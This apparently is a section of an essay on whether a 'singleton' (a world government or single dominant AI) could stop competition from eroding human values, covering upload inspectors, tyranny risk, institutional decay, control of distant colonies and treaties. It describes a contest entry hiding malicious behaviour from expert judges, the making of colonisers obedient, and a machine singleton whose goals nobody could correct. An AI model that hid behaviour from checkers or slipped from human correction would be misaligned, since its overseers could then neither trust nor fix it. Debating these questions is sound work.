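Shulman suggests a way for rival powers to build a singleton by agreement. Suppose two countries distrust each other, and each staffs its government with copies from its own loyal lineage. They want a treaty against dangerous technology, but neither will let the other's inspectors in, because they could also spy.

Two lineages of uploads could send joint inspection teams containing copies from both. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering, and they would all see the same sensor data. Any member that saw a violation could alert the world without the others' permission. Public rules would keep messages short so that nobody could hide a code in them. The inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting any secrets they had learned. More lineages could join until the teams covered the world, and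 there could be as many inspectors as other residents. Shulman thinks uploads would have to do this before they dispersed into space.

The scheme works only if both sides can trust a program they inspect together. Assadi gives a discouraging example from a 2015 programming contest where entrants had to hide malicious behaviour in code that looked innocent to expert judges. The task was to write software to check that objects due for dismantling were real nuclear warheads. The winning program changed how many bytes of the measurement it examined, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A language that allows mathematical proofs about programs might have stopped that trick, but people can still misunderstand what they have proved.

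Shulman acknowledges that the same police could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The resets would keep the inspectors loyal to whoever commanded them, regardless of the orders.

### Permanent tyranny

Caplan has argued most directly against seeking safety in a world government. On Econlib (2008) he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. He thinks that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could help bring about this greater danger.

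In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan writes that a global tyranny could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it safer, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid every change that threatens us". Its subjects would also have no freer country to compare it with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that they could not emigrate, whereas people who dislike their country's laws now sometimes can.

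Bostrom accepts much of this. He grants that if a state turns bad, rivals may overtake it, its people may leave and its reformers may learn from abroad, whereas a singleton concentrates the risk in one place. He replies that a good singleton could deliberately maintain different societies inside itself. He also argues that avoiding a singleton might not prevent tyranny. If one group gained a decisive lead in technology, it could impose its own rule, while a singleton that people had agreed on beforehand might share power and wealth more fairly.

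*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the danger as real but argues that several unlikely things would have to happen. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. A world government would already have taken the first step, so this argument is least reassuring about the policy Caplan opposes.

The disagreement depends on the probabilities of permanent tyranny and of losing human values, which nobody knows. Suppose creating a world government would raise the risk of permanent tyranny from Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent to 15 per cent. For someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad, the policy would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of losing human values by more than 10 percentage points. Assadi doubts that anyone can lower that risk much. If competition shapes history more than leaders' decisions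 do, leaders who decide to resist it will probably have little effect.

### Decay, capture and drift

A singleton could also get worse without becoming cruel. Hanson has argued that large systems tend to rot. Animals age, and old firms, legal codes and computer programs become harder to change. Competition normally replaces them with younger rivals, but a world government would have no rivals.

A singleton could keep competition among its parts. Firms could compete for customers, politicians for votes and cities for residents, and better ones could replace those that failed. But the institutions that set the rules for this competition would remain, and any decay in them would affect everyone.

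The power to change the fitness function would also attract people who wanted to use it for themselves. Suppose a ministry's budget grows with the number of agents it certifies as eudaemonic. Its officials gain by loosening the definition, and maximisers gain by helping them. After enough small changes, a tax meant to protect friendship might subsidise the agents with the best lawyers, even if nobody in the ministry wanted this result.

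Selection could act on the rulers themselves, because offices tend to go to people who are good at gaining and holding them. Bostrom recognizes that a singleton would have to keep its internal politics from producing any challenge to its constitution. Resetting the police to saved states could stop their values from drifting, but resetting the rulers would also erase whatever they had learned in office. If the rulers are never reset, their values may change with nobody above them to notice.

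In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith makes a similar point about how much control this would take. Selection happens among ideas, habits and departments as well as among minds, and it is unclear what stopping all of it would mean. He compares rulers who suppress future competitors with Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Bostrom replies that a singleton can leave people free to experiment and intervene only when something turns dangerous. This is much less oppressive than banning novelty, but the singleton has to recognise the danger while it is still strong enough to act.

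### Distance between the stars

A government on Earth may be unable to control colonists who are thousands of years' travel away. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how selection would shape them. In the model, each colony sends seeds to other stars, where they grow into new colonies and launch more seeds. If nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed places, the colonists at the frontier will be those who spread at the highest average speed.

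Suppose two groups travel ten light-years at a time at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. After each trip, one group spends 80 years building a pleasant society before it launches new seeds, and the other spends only 20. The first group then advances ten light-years every 100 years, and the second does so every 40. After 1,000 years, the first has spread 100 light-years and the second 250. The faster group would occupy nearly 16 times as much space if they started far apart, and it could surround the slower one if they started close together.

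Colonists at the frontier might also use up most of a star system's resources to launch faster or more numerous seeds, leaving little behind. The engineer Wei Dai asked Hanson in 1998 whether the pressure to do this would apply only at the borders, so that the regions behind them stayed mostly untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

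*Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, questions how much time selection would have. In Hanson's model, colonists move in short steps and so pass through many generations. If seeds can cross very long distances directly, there are few generations, so selection has little chance to change what colonists want, and their behaviour would depend more on who sent them. Hanson's later essay *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) likewise says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

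Bostrom treats controlling distant colonies as a technical problem. A singleton could give every coloniser a basic desire to obey its laws, including a law that any successors must share this desire. It could postpone settlement until this method was reliable. As technology improved, colonisers would have to check their successors more strictly, so that the chance of disobedience approached zero.

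That chance must also fall faster than the number of colonies grows. Suppose each of the first 1,000 launches has a one in a million chance of producing a disobedient colony, and the number of launches doubles every generation. If the chance stays the same, a disobedient colony becomes more likely than not within ten generations, and its descendants could then spread without limit. If the chance instead falls to a quarter of its previous value each generation, the expected number of disobedient colonies across all generations is only 0.002. Bostrom's solution is therefore possible in principle, but even one early mistake could be impossible to reverse.

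### Whether anyone could build one

Sotala expects all efforts to build a good singleton to fail. The builders of a machine singleton would have to check its goals very carefully, since nobody could correct it later, but also finish before less careful rivals. If no builder gains a large lead, many machines may compete, which the singleton was supposed to prevent.

Agreement between governments avoids part of this race but could take too long. With weekly copying, a one per cent disadvantage could nearly eliminate sharers in less than two decades, and governments have often taken longer than that to negotiate a treaty. By the time they agreed, the agents doing the negotiating might no longer want to preserve human values, and a singleton would then protect whatever values had survived the competition.

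### Treaties and deposits

Assadi describes two alternatives to a world government. Countries could coordinate without one, or defence could become so much easier than attack that they wouldn't need to coordinate. If none of the three happens, he finds it hard to see how people could avoid what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition produces a world almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which spread even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers.

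If an evolutionary future is certain when world government, strong coordination and strong defence are all absent, its probability is at least the chance that all three are absent. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of no world government, a 70 per cent chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50 per cent chance of no strong defence if both are absent. The minimum is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 per cent, reduced to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't recommend any. He argues that to dismiss the danger, one would have to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

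People and countries have coordinated without a common ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. On a much larger scale, countries agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

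Countries could also pay a deposit when they sign a treaty, as the political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed for climate agreements. If a country would gain 50 by cheating but lose a deposit of 80 if caught, a 70 per cent chance of detection makes its expected loss 56, so it keeps the treaty. With a 60 per cent chance, the expected loss is only 48, which is less than the gain from cheating. Deposits therefore need reliable inspection, and somebody has to hold the money safely.

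Treaties are most promising against dangers that everyone wants to avoid, such as an arms race. Carlsmith distinguishes these cases from conflicts in which one side wants the bad result. Two civilisations that both want to use a galaxy for something have a reason to agree not to waste it in a race. But he also imagines "locusts", agents that value growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Locusts don't regard the race as a waste, so the other side has nothing to offer them in exchange for stopping.

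The boundary between a treaty and a singleton is also unclear. A permanent alliance that could enforce limits on copying everywhere, and defeat anyone who refused, would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton. A treaty is a smaller alternative if it covers only a few dangers and leaves its members able to withdraw, but members that withdraw can resume competing.

### Strong defence and patient saving

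Defence is a more distinct alternative because it doesn't require agreement. Assadi mentions the Andaman Islanders, who kept foraging partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the far future, the expansion of the universe will move groups of galaxies too far apart to attack one another.

Until then, a fixed advantage in defence may only delay defeat. In the tax example, the untaxed neighbour becomes ten times as large as the taxed country after about 250 rounds, so the taxed country is safe until that point if an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources. If an attacker needs a hundred times as much, the country is safe for about 500 rounds. But growth can't continue forever with limited resources, and once it stops, the neighbour's lead stops increasing, so a defence that is still strong enough could last.

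Nobody knows how strong defence will be in interstellar war. Carlsmith was struck by how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours the defender. A commenter on his talk gave defence perhaps an 80 per cent chance of having the advantage, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. These are personal judgments about weapons that don't exist, so they can't support much of the argument.

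Patience can shield values from selection, and it might also let eudaemonic agents keep up with the maximisers. In the tax example, an agent that reinvests all 100 for 500 rounds ends up nearly 10,000 times as rich as one that spends 20 each round. Carlsmith, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, uses the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that agents with good values are at no disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do.

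Carlsmith thinks this assumption may well fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or exploit others, and they may have to protect fragile human bodies. They may also move more slowly because they stop to consider whether their plans are right. Locusts gain a further advantage if burning a whole galaxy gets them to the next one slightly sooner, since an agent that wants to use galaxies can't do the same without destroying them.

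Saving for later also has a downside even when it works. If the woman with the stew reinvested everything for 500 rounds, her friend would go hungry in the meantime. And her savings would be safe from much stronger neighbours only if she could defend them herself or somebody enforced her property rights.

### A world of many powers

The case for a singleton is weaker if a world of many competing powers would turn out well. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge calls a future with one dominant AI "AI monotheism" and one with many competing AIs "AI polytheism". He argues that competition can produce cooperative values under AI polytheism. If he is right, a singleton might remove the competition that sustains those values and leave them dependent on its own good intentions.

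Carlsmith agrees that even a world of locusts might be less bleak than people expect. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems. Many of them would be conscious if any mind that can model itself is conscious. They might also cooperate and remain diverse. But he is less hopeful about kindness to the weak, who have little to offer a coalition. He also warns that when competition selects only for power, anything good that merely tends to accompany power may disappear.

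Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require restricting competition a good deal, at least against locusts, despite the danger of tyranny. A member of his audience suggested allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. Carlsmith answered that this would help if only a narrow range of values caused the trouble, but that we would also have to consider the other possible disadvantages of good agents. Such a rule would leave people much freer than a tax on every maximiser. But enforcing it would still mean inspecting anyone who could create a new mind or launch a probe, which would take much of the surveillance a permanent tyranny would need.
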